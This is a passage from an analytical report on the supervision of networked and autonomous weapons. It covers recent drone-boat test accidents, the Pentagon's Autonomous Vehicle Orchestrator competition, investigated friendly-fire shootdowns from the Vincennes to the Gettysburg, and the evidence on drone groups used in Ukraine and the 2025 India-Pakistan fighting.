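The next accident happened on 23 June in Channel Islands Harbor, where a support boat was towing an uncrewed vessel out to sea. The Navy told DefenseScoop that the vessel had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on" (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*). The uncrewed vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. The Navy halted the activity for a safety review and said it was adding safety procedures, but did not describe them.

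The Navy did not answer when DefenseScoop asked whether the command came from a person or a technical fault. The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* attributes it to a human participant, which the Navy has not confirmed. In either case, the vessel started its engine on command while under tow. The accident would not have happened if the vessel had rejected such commands until its crew had released the towline.

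In July, during a test to show off the Pentagon's leading drone boats, one boat stopped unexpectedly. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second boat hit the side of the first, flew over its deck and landed back in the water, according to Reuters, which obtained videos of the crash. The boats came from two competitors, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. The Maritime Executive judged from the video that the stopped boat was Saronic's and the other was BlackSea's.

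It is unclear whose software caused the crash. TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China*, which carries the full Reuters investigation, cites one person with direct knowledge who blamed the June and July accidents on human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and outside autonomy software. If that is right, the accidents arose partly at the kind of interface that the Navy's architecture is meant to standardise. But the claim rests on one anonymous source, and the Navy and both boat makers declined to comment.

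After the July crash, DIU indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels, two people told Reuters. The Pentagon did not answer questions about the pause. The pause suggests that officials had concerns about the software, but it does not establish that L3Harris caused the collision. The company said it stood behind its product's safety. The Navy unit that bought the boats also came under review because of the setbacks, and Reuters' sources said the Pentagon might restructure it or shut it down.

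L3Harris and Anduril were two of the three companies that DIU had chosen under ACT to coordinate large swarms. The failures occurred in peacetime tests, with no enemy jamming the links or sending false data.

### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator

On 13 January 2026 DIU, DAWG and the Navy launched a new competition for the connecting software, the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator (AVO). DIU (2026) wants commanders to be able to give the software orders by voice, text or touch. Up to $100 million was available, and DIU expected to make several awards. The press has also called the competition a $100 million contest for voice-controlled drone swarms.

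Companies had until 25 January to apply, and those DIU selected had to be ready for testing within ten days. DIU planned six months of increasingly difficult rounds and would eliminate any company that failed one. TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI were among the competitors.

Voice control lets soldiers give orders while watching for danger, but it adds another source of error. An orchestrator might misrecognize "Bravo" in the noise of battle, or recognize it correctly and still produce the wrong plan. It could repeat its plan to the supervisor before acting, which would let the supervisor catch some errors but take up their time.

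On 19 November 2026 the Department of War announced that it had advanced the programme, but it had named no winners. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the department will publish the results only when the challenge is complete. ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* says that evaluators tested the entries live and considered whether they reduced the operator's workload and could work with a range of vehicles. Without the results, the announcement is evidence that the government ran such tests, but not of how often the software passed or what happened when it failed.

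Other programmes already depend on the orchestrator. ExecutiveGov's *DIU Opens SWAP-USV Sprint 2 for Maritime Counter-Air Systems* reports that DIU has asked companies competing to supply armed drone boats to offer control systems compatible with AVO. The boats should be easier to combine if they all work with AVO. But if DIU buys orchestrators from several winners, two neighbouring units might use different ones, and the orchestrators would have to coordinate which vehicles each controls and which targets each has taken.

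### Trials between allies

Coalitions face further obstacles. Allies may not share encryption keys or classified sensor data, and a British supervisor may have no authority to give an Australian boat a task. Australia, Britain and the United States are working on such problems under AUKUS, a security partnership they formed in 2021.

In April 2023 the three countries ran air and ground vehicles together as a swarm at Upavon in southern England, where the vehicles detected and tracked military targets. According to the British government, the countries exchanged AI models and retrained some of them during flight. In a later trial in South Australia, they exposed autonomous vehicles to jamming and other electronic attacks.

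Vehicles that share a model are more likely to give a truck the same label, which removes one source of misunderstanding. But a flaw in that model can affect three armed forces at once, and a model that engineers retrain during a mission may no longer behave as it did when each country tested it. The governments' announcements of these trials describe what the teams achieved but give no error rates, which would show how serious these problems are.

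The Lanternfish demonstration in 2026 brought together underwater technology from the three AUKUS countries, although Anduril's press release does not describe it as an AUKUS event. The release, published as Seapower's *Anduril Tracks Underwater Threats at US Navy Lanternfish Exercise* (2026), describes how one warning passed between equipment from different makers. An Ultra Maritime sonar detected an underwater vehicle and sent the track to Anduril's seabed device. Anduril's Lattice software then sent it to the Navy's own control system, where an operator saw it seconds later. Anduril says neither side needed to write custom software.

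If that account is accurate, the systems could exchange messages and share a picture of the situation, which is progress. But Anduril describes information moving towards the operator, not the operator sending tasks back to vehicles from several makers, so the trial is weak evidence that the vehicles would interpret an order the same way or follow the same rules about who could cancel it. Anduril also says the sequence worked "repeatedly" without giving the number of attempts. Even if it had worked 20 times out of 20, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 14 percent, because a system that fails that often still has about a 5 percent chance of 20 successes in a row.

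### Demonstrations and independent tests

Much of the public evidence that different makers' machines can work together comes from the makers. When Anduril won its ACT contract in 2024, it told Defense One that Navy operators had used Lattice in an exercise to connect more than a dozen uncrewed systems and data feeds. It also said a single soldier had used Lattice to manage several aircraft that found and destroyed a missile site. These claims may well be true, but the drone boats that idled in May 2025 also ran Lattice, so a few successful exercises did not reliably show how the software would perform with other vehicles.

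The Maritime Executive's *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy* describes a later example. Navigation software from HD Hyundai, a South Korean shipbuilder, ran together with Anduril's Lattice on a 368-ton vessel near Long Beach for about three and a half hours. The companies reported that the vessel navigated by itself, accepted changes to its mission, worked with other vessels and responded to system failures. The US and South Korean navies took part, so the companies are unlikely to have made an outright false claim. But they had spent two years on their partnership, and companies staging a demonstration can choose conditions in which they expect to succeed.

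News coverage of failures has the opposite bias, because journalists rarely report on a boat that works normally. Anduril called the crashes and other problems in Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* "isolated examples" from hundreds of tests. Its spokesperson said that its Altius drone had flown more than 2,000 hours but did not give the results of those flights, and Reuters could not determine how many had failed. Neither the company's successes nor the reported crashes are enough to calculate a failure rate.

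Government tests can be better evidence if the government chooses the conditions and publishes failures as well as successes. MarineLink's *Romulus USV Passes Critical Military Test* (2026) reports that two boats from the shipbuilder HII went through company demonstrations, government-led assessments of their autonomy and tests in degraded conditions. DIU recognised the project as complete, but the public account comes from HII and covers two boats of the same design running HII's software.

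In DIU's competition for armed drone boats, each selected company will first run its own demonstration on the water. Military operators will then test its boat for three weeks at Little Creek in Virginia, against drones and rotary-wing targets and under jamming. DIU plans to begin testing in the water in early 2027. The three-week test should reveal more than a short demonstration, but each entry is a complete package of vessel, launcher and weapon. A boat could therefore pass by shooting down every target on its own and still mistake another company's drone for a target.

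## Accident reports: mistaken attacks by networked air defences

Air-defence crews have mistaken friendly and civilian aircraft for targets in combat, and military investigators have reconstructed several of these cases in detail. Their reports are the closest thing to a long record of networked weapons under human supervision.

An air-defence system collects data from its own radar and, over radio links, from other ships or missile batteries. It also uses identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a transmitter sends a coded query and equipment aboard a friendly aircraft replies automatically. Software combines this information into numbered tracks, one for each object in the sky, and the crew usually decides whether to fire at the object.

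These systems are not swarms, but like an orchestrator they label objects for people who can't see them directly.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. An Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and fighter jets. Seven minutes later, the cruiser shot down the Airbus with two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard.

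Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, published as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The cruiser's recordings show that the airliner stayed in its assigned corridor, climbed steadily and transmitted a civilian code, but the crew believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving towards them.

The F-14 label came from a single IFF reply, a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. To query an aircraft, the operator set a "range gate", which limited the equipment to replies from a chosen distance. The gate didn't follow a moving aircraft unless the operator moved it by hand, and he had left it over Bandar Abbas. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, so the reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground there. The crew never received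 the code again but kept the F-14 label.

The altitude error came later, 20 to 30 seconds before the captain, William Rogers, decided to fire. A petty officer began reporting that the aircraft was descending, although the readout at his station would have shown it climbing. The large screens that Rogers relied on could not show altitude in real time. His air-warfare adviser had a readout in front of him but passed on the report without checking it. Rogers had already held fire once, when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, because the cruiser had detected no radar signals from it. He decided to fire when it was about nine miles away.

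A reused track number may explain the altitude report. Cox (2018), director of the Navy's history office, writes in *The Fog of War* that Rogers asked about track 4474, the number he had for the airliner. By then the computer had matched the airliner to a track from a nearby frigate, USS Sides, and was using the frigate's track number, 4131. It had reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet over the Gulf of Oman that was descending towards its carrier. The crew answered that 4474 was descending at 450 knots, which was correct for the Navy jet.

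Cox presents this as fact, while *The Vicennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper, treats it as one possible explanation. General George Crist, who reviewed Fogarty's findings as head of US Central Command, preferred a psychological explanation. Navy medical specialists had suggested that a man convinced he was under attack might misread data that didn't fit that belief. The two explanations are compatible, since the wrong track could have caused the petty officer's first report, and his expectation of an attack could have led him to keep repeating it.

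The commander of the Sides correctly concluded that the aircraft was an airliner. He saw it climbing, detected no fighter radar, and got no reaction when he pointed his own missile radar at it. But he assumed that the more advanced cruiser had better information, so he did not pass on his view. Rogers never received this judgement, the only correct one, even though the ships' computers were exchanging tracks.

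Radio warnings did not help either. According to Cox, the Vincennes broadcast ten on distress frequencies and none on the air traffic control frequencies the pilot was using for much of the flight. Warnings could also be dangerous. Less than a month earlier, a British Airways flight near Dubai nearly hit another civilian aircraft after turning as a different American warship directed.

Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the altitude report mattered. Crist thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably was not, because the aircraft had left a military airfield, was heading straight for the ship and did not answer its warnings. If Crowe was right, a better display alone might not have saved the airliner.

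Crowe still recommended redesigning the displays to separate crucial information from the rest, and looking into showing on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He endorsed a stronger role for the ship's air-warfare coordinator. The Pentagon also planned psychological testing for operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The Pentagon disciplined nobody, though relatives of some of the victims later sued.

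### Three Patriot accidents in Iraq

The Patriot is an American missile system that defends troops and bases against aircraft and missiles. In its semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, the system launches unless an operator intervenes, so, like the Phalanx gun, it technically meets the definition of an autonomous weapon. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) explains that Safeguard would have fought at the edge of space in a nuclear war, whereas the Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and tracks are easier to misidentify.

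The first accident happened early in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait at night. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, reports that as the Tornado began its descent, a Patriot battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile heading directly for the battery. Such missiles home in on radars. The computer used broad criteria to identify them because there are many types around the world, and the Tornado's flight path met those criteria.

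The battery queried the aircraft and got no reply. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, as their rules allowed, and killed both airmen. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

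Several checks failed together here, and they were not all independent. The inquiry thought the missing communications might have contributed to the missing codes. Suppose each of three checks fails once in 100 flights. If the failures are independent, all three checks fail together once in a million flights. If two of the checks always fail together because they share a fault, all three fail once in 10,000 flights.

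The British inquiry recommended closer coordination over the use of airspace and research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail. A senior commander added that every aircraft's IFF should be tested after take-off and that any failure should trigger a cockpit warning.

Two days after the Tornado's loss, the pilot of an American F-16 received a warning that a radar had targeted his aircraft. He assumed the radar was Iraqi and fired a missile at it, according to an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that the radar belonged to a Patriot battery, which had mistakenly tracked the F-16. Of all these accidents, this one most resembles the interactions in escalation theory, because the equipment of both the battery and the aircraft made the other look hostile. It differs in that a person decided to fire and both were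 on the same side.

By April, commanders had ordered the batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that people could check again before anything fired. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted to prepare for a launch, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor searched for a target with its own radar and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

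According to Hawley, the director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot what his order would do. Without the standby rule, the system would presumably have fired at the false track anyway. The rule let people prevent the launch, but only if they understood how the two settings worked together. An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considered the recommendation unfair and an example of hindsight bias.

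### Why the Patriot crews trusted the system

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged the Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success because the batteries had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. But it found that the encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Links between the Patriot and other air defences were weak, so a battery could be "very much alone". The operating procedure was largely automatic, which suited a heavy missile attack but not conditions in which many friendly aircraft were flying.

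Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every ballistic missile that the Patriots engaged. There were two mistaken shootdowns, about one for every 20,000 sorties, but because real missiles were so rare, they made up 18 percent of the 11 American Patriot engagements. A swarm searching a city for a few rocket launchers among thousands of trucks would face the same problem.

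*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) traces the accidents to decisions made years earlier. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the Army did not fully correct this or cover it in operators' training. Army investigators criticised the training for rewarding "rote drills" over judgement, so operators' automation bias came partly from how the Army had trained them. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also weakened operators' ability to keep track of everything else in the air.

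The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. Hawley's 2004 assessment had called for more effective human supervision, but by 2017 he doubted that people could supervise such a system reliably. The general who asked him to investigate had described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Supervision experiments have hardly tested long quiet periods broken by sudden emergencies, so Hawley's account is useful evidence, although it comes from one specialist's experience rather than a controlled comparison.

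After the F/A-18 accident, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This weakened their defence against ballistic missiles, which, as Hawley points out, often arrive too quickly for anyone to obtain such approval. The batteries launched nothing more during the war, but by luck there were no more missiles to stop.

Hawley credits the Army with accepting afterwards that the system can be wrong and teaching trainees to question its classifications. But he wrote in 2017 that the Army had not substantially lengthened training, that operators still moved to other jobs before becoming proficient, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software.

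### USS Gettysburg and the returning jets

Shortly before 2 a.m. on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at an American F/A-18 that was about to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected before the missile hit. The cruiser then fired at a second F/A-18, whose pilot accelerated, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it. Hours earlier, the carrier's group had carried out its first strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen, and the Houthis had responded with drones and cruise missiles. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports the Navy's finding that the cruiser's crew had misidentified the first jet as a Houthi anti-ship missile.

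Two systems that should have prevented this had been failing for weeks. Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had repeatedly gone down. The IFF had sometimes shown out-of-date information or failed to match its replies with the ships' shared tracks. The strike group had left the IFF faults essentially unaddressed, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

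A new shift had just taken over in the cruiser's combat information centre, and nobody had told them that the IFF was malfunctioning. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the returning jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts, although other data should have shown that they were friendly. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead had technical problems.

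A missing IFF reply means little if the equipment is broken. Suppose that of every 100 approaching objects, 95 are friendly aircraft and five are enemy missiles, and that a working IFF gets a reply from 99 percent of the aircraft and none of the missiles. An object that does not reply is then about 84 percent likely to be an enemy. If the IFF has stopped working, nothing replies, and the likelihood is only 5 percent. The screen may look identical in both cases, so a supervisor has to know whether the equipment is working.

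The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group it was defending on only seven of the previous 45 days and took no part in planning the strike on Yemen. Task & Purpose reports that the Navy concluded missed training before the deployment had "adversely impacted interoperability" between the cruiser and the carrier's aircraft. That night, the cruiser and the carrier gave aircrews conflicting information, and calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored. A Navy statement quoted by Janes cites a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that people on the cruiser did not do enough to challenge a mistake.

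The investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent", though they acknowledged that earlier events, some beyond his control, had left him with a poor grasp of the situation. In 1988, Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently on similarly false information. One difference is that Rogers had only minutes to discover what was wrong, whereas the Gettysburg's faults had persisted for weeks and its captain could have learned of them.

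A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software fault affected ships across the fleet. Crews on other ships could therefore have made the same mistake. By December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting this and other weaknesses in Aegis, the combat system on both the Gettysburg and the Vincennes, and had started 15 training initiatives.

### Three American jets over Kuwait

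On 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters during a war with Iran. All six crew members ejected safely, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident, according to *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East. Janes reports that Kuwait's defence ministry had announced it earlier that day.

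In its statement, CENTCOM said that Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones were attacking at the time, but did not describe what the Kuwaiti crews saw or who approved the launches. The loss of three jets could mean that a single misidentification spread through a network, or that several crews made separate mistakes under attack. The case is good evidence that allied defences still shoot down friendly aircraft, but it cannot yet show where the failure occurred.

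### How the failures compare

| Case | What people saw or heard | Failed link | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | An aircraft labelled as an F-14 and reported to be descending | An IFF reply, and perhaps a track number, that belonged to another aircraft | Captain ordered the launch after advisers failed to check the altitude |
| Tornado, March 2003 | The symbol for an anti-radiation missile | No IFF reply; backup codes and a direct link to headquarters missing | Crew accepted the classification and fired |
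| F-16, March 2003 | A warning in the cockpit that a radar had targeted the aircraft | The Patriot radar and the F-16 failed to recognise each other as friendly | Pilot fired at the radar |
| F/A-18, April 2003 | A ballistic missile that did not exist | A false radar track; an order whose effect depended on the launchers' mode | Director readied the launchers, and the system fired automatically |
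| Gettysburg, 2024 | Returning jets shown as unknown contacts | Faulty IFF and Link 16; no warning to the new shift | Captain ordered the launch |
| Kuwait, 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Telling supervisors to trust their equipment less would not have prevented all of these accidents. The Patriot crew might not have shot down the Tornado if they had doubted their computer. But the Vincennes crew might have spared the airliner if they had believed their computer, which showed its altitude correctly, instead of each other. A supervisor needs to know which information is reliable at that moment, and that is harder to teach than general trust or suspicion.

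More connections between systems would not always help. The Patriot battery lacked a wider picture because it was poorly connected, but on the Vincennes the exchange of tracks between ships may have caused the confusion over the track number. Swarms will depend far more on such exchanges. If 100 drones share tracks, the software will have to merge and renumber them constantly, and a supervisor who refers to a target by an old number could approve an attack on something else.

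These accidents do not show that removing people would have made the systems safer. Crowe stressed that Aegis was not designed to identify types of aircraft, so the software could not have identified the aircraft any better than Rogers did. In April 2003, the Patriot fired automatically at a missile that did not exist.

### Mistakes that nobody counted

All but one of the investigations described here were conducted by the armed forces involved or a panel advising them, and early official statements could be badly wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Crowe's first description of the Vincennes incident with Fogarty's findings. Crowe had announced that the airliner was diving and outside its normal corridor, but it was climbing and within the corridor. According to Cox, the public version of Fogarty's report initially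 omitted that the cruiser had entered Iranian waters. Fogarty had no access to the wreckage or the flight recorder, which he had requested from Iran.

In the Gettysburg case, the Navy withheld the names of those responsible and details of any punishments. It replaced the captain a little over a month later, but The Washington Times describes this as the end of a standard two-year tour, so it is unclear whether the replacement was a penalty. The full Defense Science Board report on the Patriot is classified.

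The investigators' criticisms of their own side are more convincing than their excuses for it, because they had less reason to invent the criticisms. The British inquiry into the Tornado is also more convincing than most, because it had access to American witnesses and found fault with both the Patriot battery and the British aircraft.

The larger problem is that investigators study accidents, not the occasions when a crew nearly fired and stopped. *Meaning-less Human Control*, an academic study of air defences, compares the Vincennes and Patriot cases with the destruction of airliners over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020, but the missiles hit in all of these cases. Hawley heard only anecdotes about several near-shootdowns by Patriots in the 1991 Gulf War. The Sides commander's judgement is on record because the Vincennes fired at the same aircraft.

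Without those cases, nobody can calculate how often human supervision works. The accident rate is also uncertain. If the two Patriot shootdowns were independent, the rate in similar conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 170,000 sorties to one in 5,700. The real uncertainty is wider, because the batteries shared software and training, and many of the 41,000 sorties may never have come within a Patriot's range.

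## Observation of war: what groups of drones have done in combat

Governments have used groups of drones in combat in Ukraine and South Asia, so there is now some evidence about weapons closer to a swarm than an air-defence battery. Most of this evidence comes from those governments and the companies that sell the software.

### Operation Spider's Web

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian airbases with small four-rotor drones. Ukrainian agents had hired truck drivers to carry wooden sheds thousands of kilometres across Russia without telling them what was inside. According to Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work*, the trucks parked near the bases, the shed roofs lifted and 117 drones flew out. Ukraine says it damaged or destroyed 41 aircraft, a figure Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) attributes to Ukrainian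 intelligence. Satellite images confirm part of this claim. At the Olenegorsk base, Janes identified four Tu-95 bombers and a transport aircraft that had been destroyed.

President Zelensky said each drone in the Spider's Web operation had its own pilot, according to The Express Tribune's *Untangling the Spider's Web of Ukraine*. If so, the operation needed about as many pilots as drones and provides no evidence that one person can supervise a large group. Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026) calls the operation a feat of coordination, not machine autonomy. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), an analysis on a Ukrainian military news site, credits 18 months of preparation and says the drones did not operate as a collective intelligence.

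Other accounts describe a larger role for software. Ukraine's security service announced that the drones operated autonomously and used artificial intelligence to find weak points on the aircraft, according to Grey Dynamics' *Operation Spiderweb*. The Express Tribune suggests that onboard software may have been a backup in case the drones lost their signal, and cites a report that Ukraine trained the software on hundreds of images of Russian bombers in a museum.

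Both official statements could be true if pilots flew the drones and software took over when a link failed. A drone would be an autonomous weapon if it lost its link before the pilot had picked a target and then found a bomber by itself, but not if it only finished an attack on a bomber the pilot had already picked. It is unclear whether any drone found a bomber by itself.

### Three drones and one pilot

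Ukrainian forces have also used drones that do coordinate with one another. The most detailed account is *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, a 2025 Wall Street Journal report republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima. It relies mainly on an unnamed Ukrainian officer and Swarmer, the company that makes the software.

The officer said his unit had used the software more than a hundred times, usually with three drones, and that other units had used up to eight. In a common mission, one drone scouts and two carry small bombs. The operator gives them a zone to search for an enemy position, such as a trench. The scout maps a route for the bombers. The software determines which bomber drops its bombs and when, and can change the order if a battery runs low.

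These missions need a planner, a drone operator and a navigator. The officer said the same job would take nine people without the software. One operator can handle three drones, but a group of three still needs a crew of three. At one stage the drones also exchanged so much data that they overloaded their own network, so the size of a group also depends on how much data its network can carry.

Accounts differ on who approves the attack. Fink and Westlake (2026), who develop such systems, write in *NATO Drones* that the operator checks what the drones have found, confirms the target and makes the final decision. The Journal writes that the operator gives the drones a search zone and "the command to engage when it is spotted". This could mean that the operator waits for the scout's pictures and then orders the attack, in which case a person has chosen the target. It could also mean that the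 operator gives both orders at the start and the software chooses the trench, which would make the group an autonomous weapon. Swarmer's assurance that a human ultimately decides whether to pull the trigger fits both readings, because sending armed drones into a zone with orders to attack is also a human decision.

### How often Ukraine uses such groups

Swarmer says that its software first saw combat in April 2024 and has since completed more than 100,000 combat missions. Fink and Westlake repeat the figure but do not independently confirm it. The figure may include missions in which the software helped a single drone, so it is not necessarily a count of coordinated attacks.

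*The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that forces in Ukraine have not used swarms "on any meaningful scale". The disagreement is partly about terms, because RUSI uses "swarm" for groups that react collectively to new situations and prefers "single operator, multi-platform" for current technology. Three drones that share information and divide an attack between them are a swarm in the sense used so far in this report, though a very small one. *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2025) found that, when the Journal's story appeared, some specialist outlets described the technology as still in testing and others as in regular use.

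The evidence is good enough to conclude that small coordinated groups of drones have fought in Ukraine, because an officer, the maker and outside analysts all describe them. The evidence on how many attacks they have carried out is much weaker, and nobody has published how often they hit the wrong target.

*Multi-drone control* (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, November 2026) describes a system for delivering cargo in which an operator marks an area on a map and software plans routes for a whole group of drones, so that they fly there without satellite navigation and without colliding. The ministry says that one battalion doubled its deliveries within a month. The operator switches between drones with one click and flies each by hand in the final minutes, which one person can do only if the drones arrive one after another. If ten armed drones had to strike together, they would need ten pilots,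 or software would have to fly the final minutes.

Russia launches far more drones at once. Its long-range Shahed attacks can involve hundreds, mixed with decoys that draw the defenders' fire, but their size alone does not make them swarms. According to Militarnyi, the drones generally follow assigned routes, and no public evidence shows hundreds of them sharing out targets or reorganising an attack after losses. Some decoys may relay signals for the others. The Lieber Institute, by contrast, says analysts have often described Russian long-range attacks as having one lead drone that coordinates the rest. If so, an error or deception that affects the leader would pass to every follower.

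Israel may have used a swarm in combat earlier. In 2021, its military officials told local media that small drones had located, identified and attacked militants in Gaza. The military appears to have said nothing about swarming since and declined to comment to the Journal.

### How jamming moves targeting onto the drone

A pilot's commands reach a drone by radio, and a jammer drowns them out with a stronger signal. In open air, a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance it travels. The strength of the jamming at the drone compared with that of the pilot's signal is therefore:

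J/S = (jammer's power ÷ pilot's power) × (distance to pilot ÷ distance to jammer)²

If a pilot's transmitter is 10 kilometres from a tank carrying an equally powerful jammer, a drone halfway between them receives both signals at the same strength. At 500 metres from the tank, the jamming is about 360 times stronger than the pilot's signal. Good radios can tolerate some jamming, but hills and buildings weaken the pilot's signal further as the drone descends. Control is therefore most likely to fail just before the drone hits its target.

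A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. In that time a truck driving at 50 kilometres an hour moves 250 metres, so a drone that kept its course would miss. Usually the pilot marks the truck on the screen while the link still works, and software then keeps the truck in the middle of the picture and steers towards it, so a person has still chosen the target. But a stronger jammer can cut the link before the drone's camera has found any truck. The drone then has to go home, crash or search for something that matches a stored description, and if it attacks what it finds, it is an autonomous weapon. Better jamming therefore gives the side flying the drones a reason to hand the choice of target to software earlier.

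Analysts at the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, cited by the Lieber Institute, have documented a steady move in this direction. Marc Lange, an adviser quoted by Kryzhanivska, says Ukrainian drones have long been able to complete the final stretch by themselves but companies "won't advertise this". He made the claim in a social media post and gave no figures, but it is plausible because manufacturers who want foreign customers have a reason to stress human control.

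Fink and Westlake concede that once drones enter contested airspace and communications start to fail, there may be little chance to correct bad intelligence, and autonomy can speed up the consequences. This danger applies to their own products. For example, if soldiers capture an enemy trench by noon, a drone that their own side launched with the morning's information may bomb them.

### What footage can't show

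The many videos of drone attacks are poor evidence of who or what chose the target. A video of a drone flying into a tank would look much the same if a pilot steered it all the way, if software followed a tank that the pilot had marked, or if software found the tank. Steady flight is little evidence that software was guiding the attack, because even a hand-flown drone has an autopilot that smooths its movements.

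Accounts of Spider's Web differ widely on how much the drones decided for themselves. Grey Dynamics studied the movements of one drone and judged it "highly likely" that onboard artificial intelligence was making decisions. CEPA's *Ukraine Attack the Spider's Web Still Needs Humans* describes operators steering the drones towards fuel tanks and other weak points that planners had marked beforehand. It says software may have guided the last moments of flight, but that there is no direct evidence for this.

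Coordination is just as hard to see. Militarnyi notes that drones following a synchronised plan can look like drones that communicate with one another. A video of two bombers arriving at a trench ten seconds apart doesn't show whether the second responded to the first or just followed a schedule. The drones' records could show which happened if they included when each command arrived and when the software locked onto a target. But armies have little reason to publish records that would help an enemy jam the next attack, and a drone that explodes destroys its copy.

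### The drone exchanges between India and Pakistan

In May 2025 India and Pakistan attacked each other with drones, the first time two nuclear powers had done so. *Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025) reconstructs the fighting and warns about the amount of false information from both countries. On 22 April gunmen had killed 26 people at a tourist site in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and, early on 7 May, struck nine sites that it called terrorist infrastructure. Pakistan appears to have shot down several Indian aircraft within hours.

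That night, according to India, Pakistan attacked 15 places with drones and missiles. India retaliated on the morning of 8 May by sending Israeli-made Harpy and Harop drones against air-defence radars, a response it described as "in the same domain, with the same intensity". Pakistan reported that four soldiers were wounded and one civilian was killed. The following night, both sides launched drones again. On the night of 9–10 May, Pakistan used larger attack drones and ballistic missiles, and India struck at least 11 military sites, including an airbase near Pakistan's capital. A ceasefire followed later on 10 May.

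*Battlefield Lessons of Operation Sindoor* (Ladwig, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 300 drones in Pakistan's first large raid and about 600 in its second. Most were basic models that did little damage. Pakistan apparently sent the drones partly to make Indian crews switch on their radars, which it could then detect and map.

Pakistan denied until the final night that it had sent any drones. Drones make such denials easier because there is no pilot to capture. The Stimson Center argues that, because of this denial, Pakistanis saw India's reply on 8 May as fresh aggression. Even those who believed India may have thought the reply excessive, because it reached Pakistan's two largest cities while Pakistan's drones had gone to smaller ones. This resembles inadvertent escalation, except that Pakistan's commanders presumably knew what they had launched, so the misunderstanding was mostly among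 people who could press them to retaliate.

### Did the drones limit the fighting or widen it?

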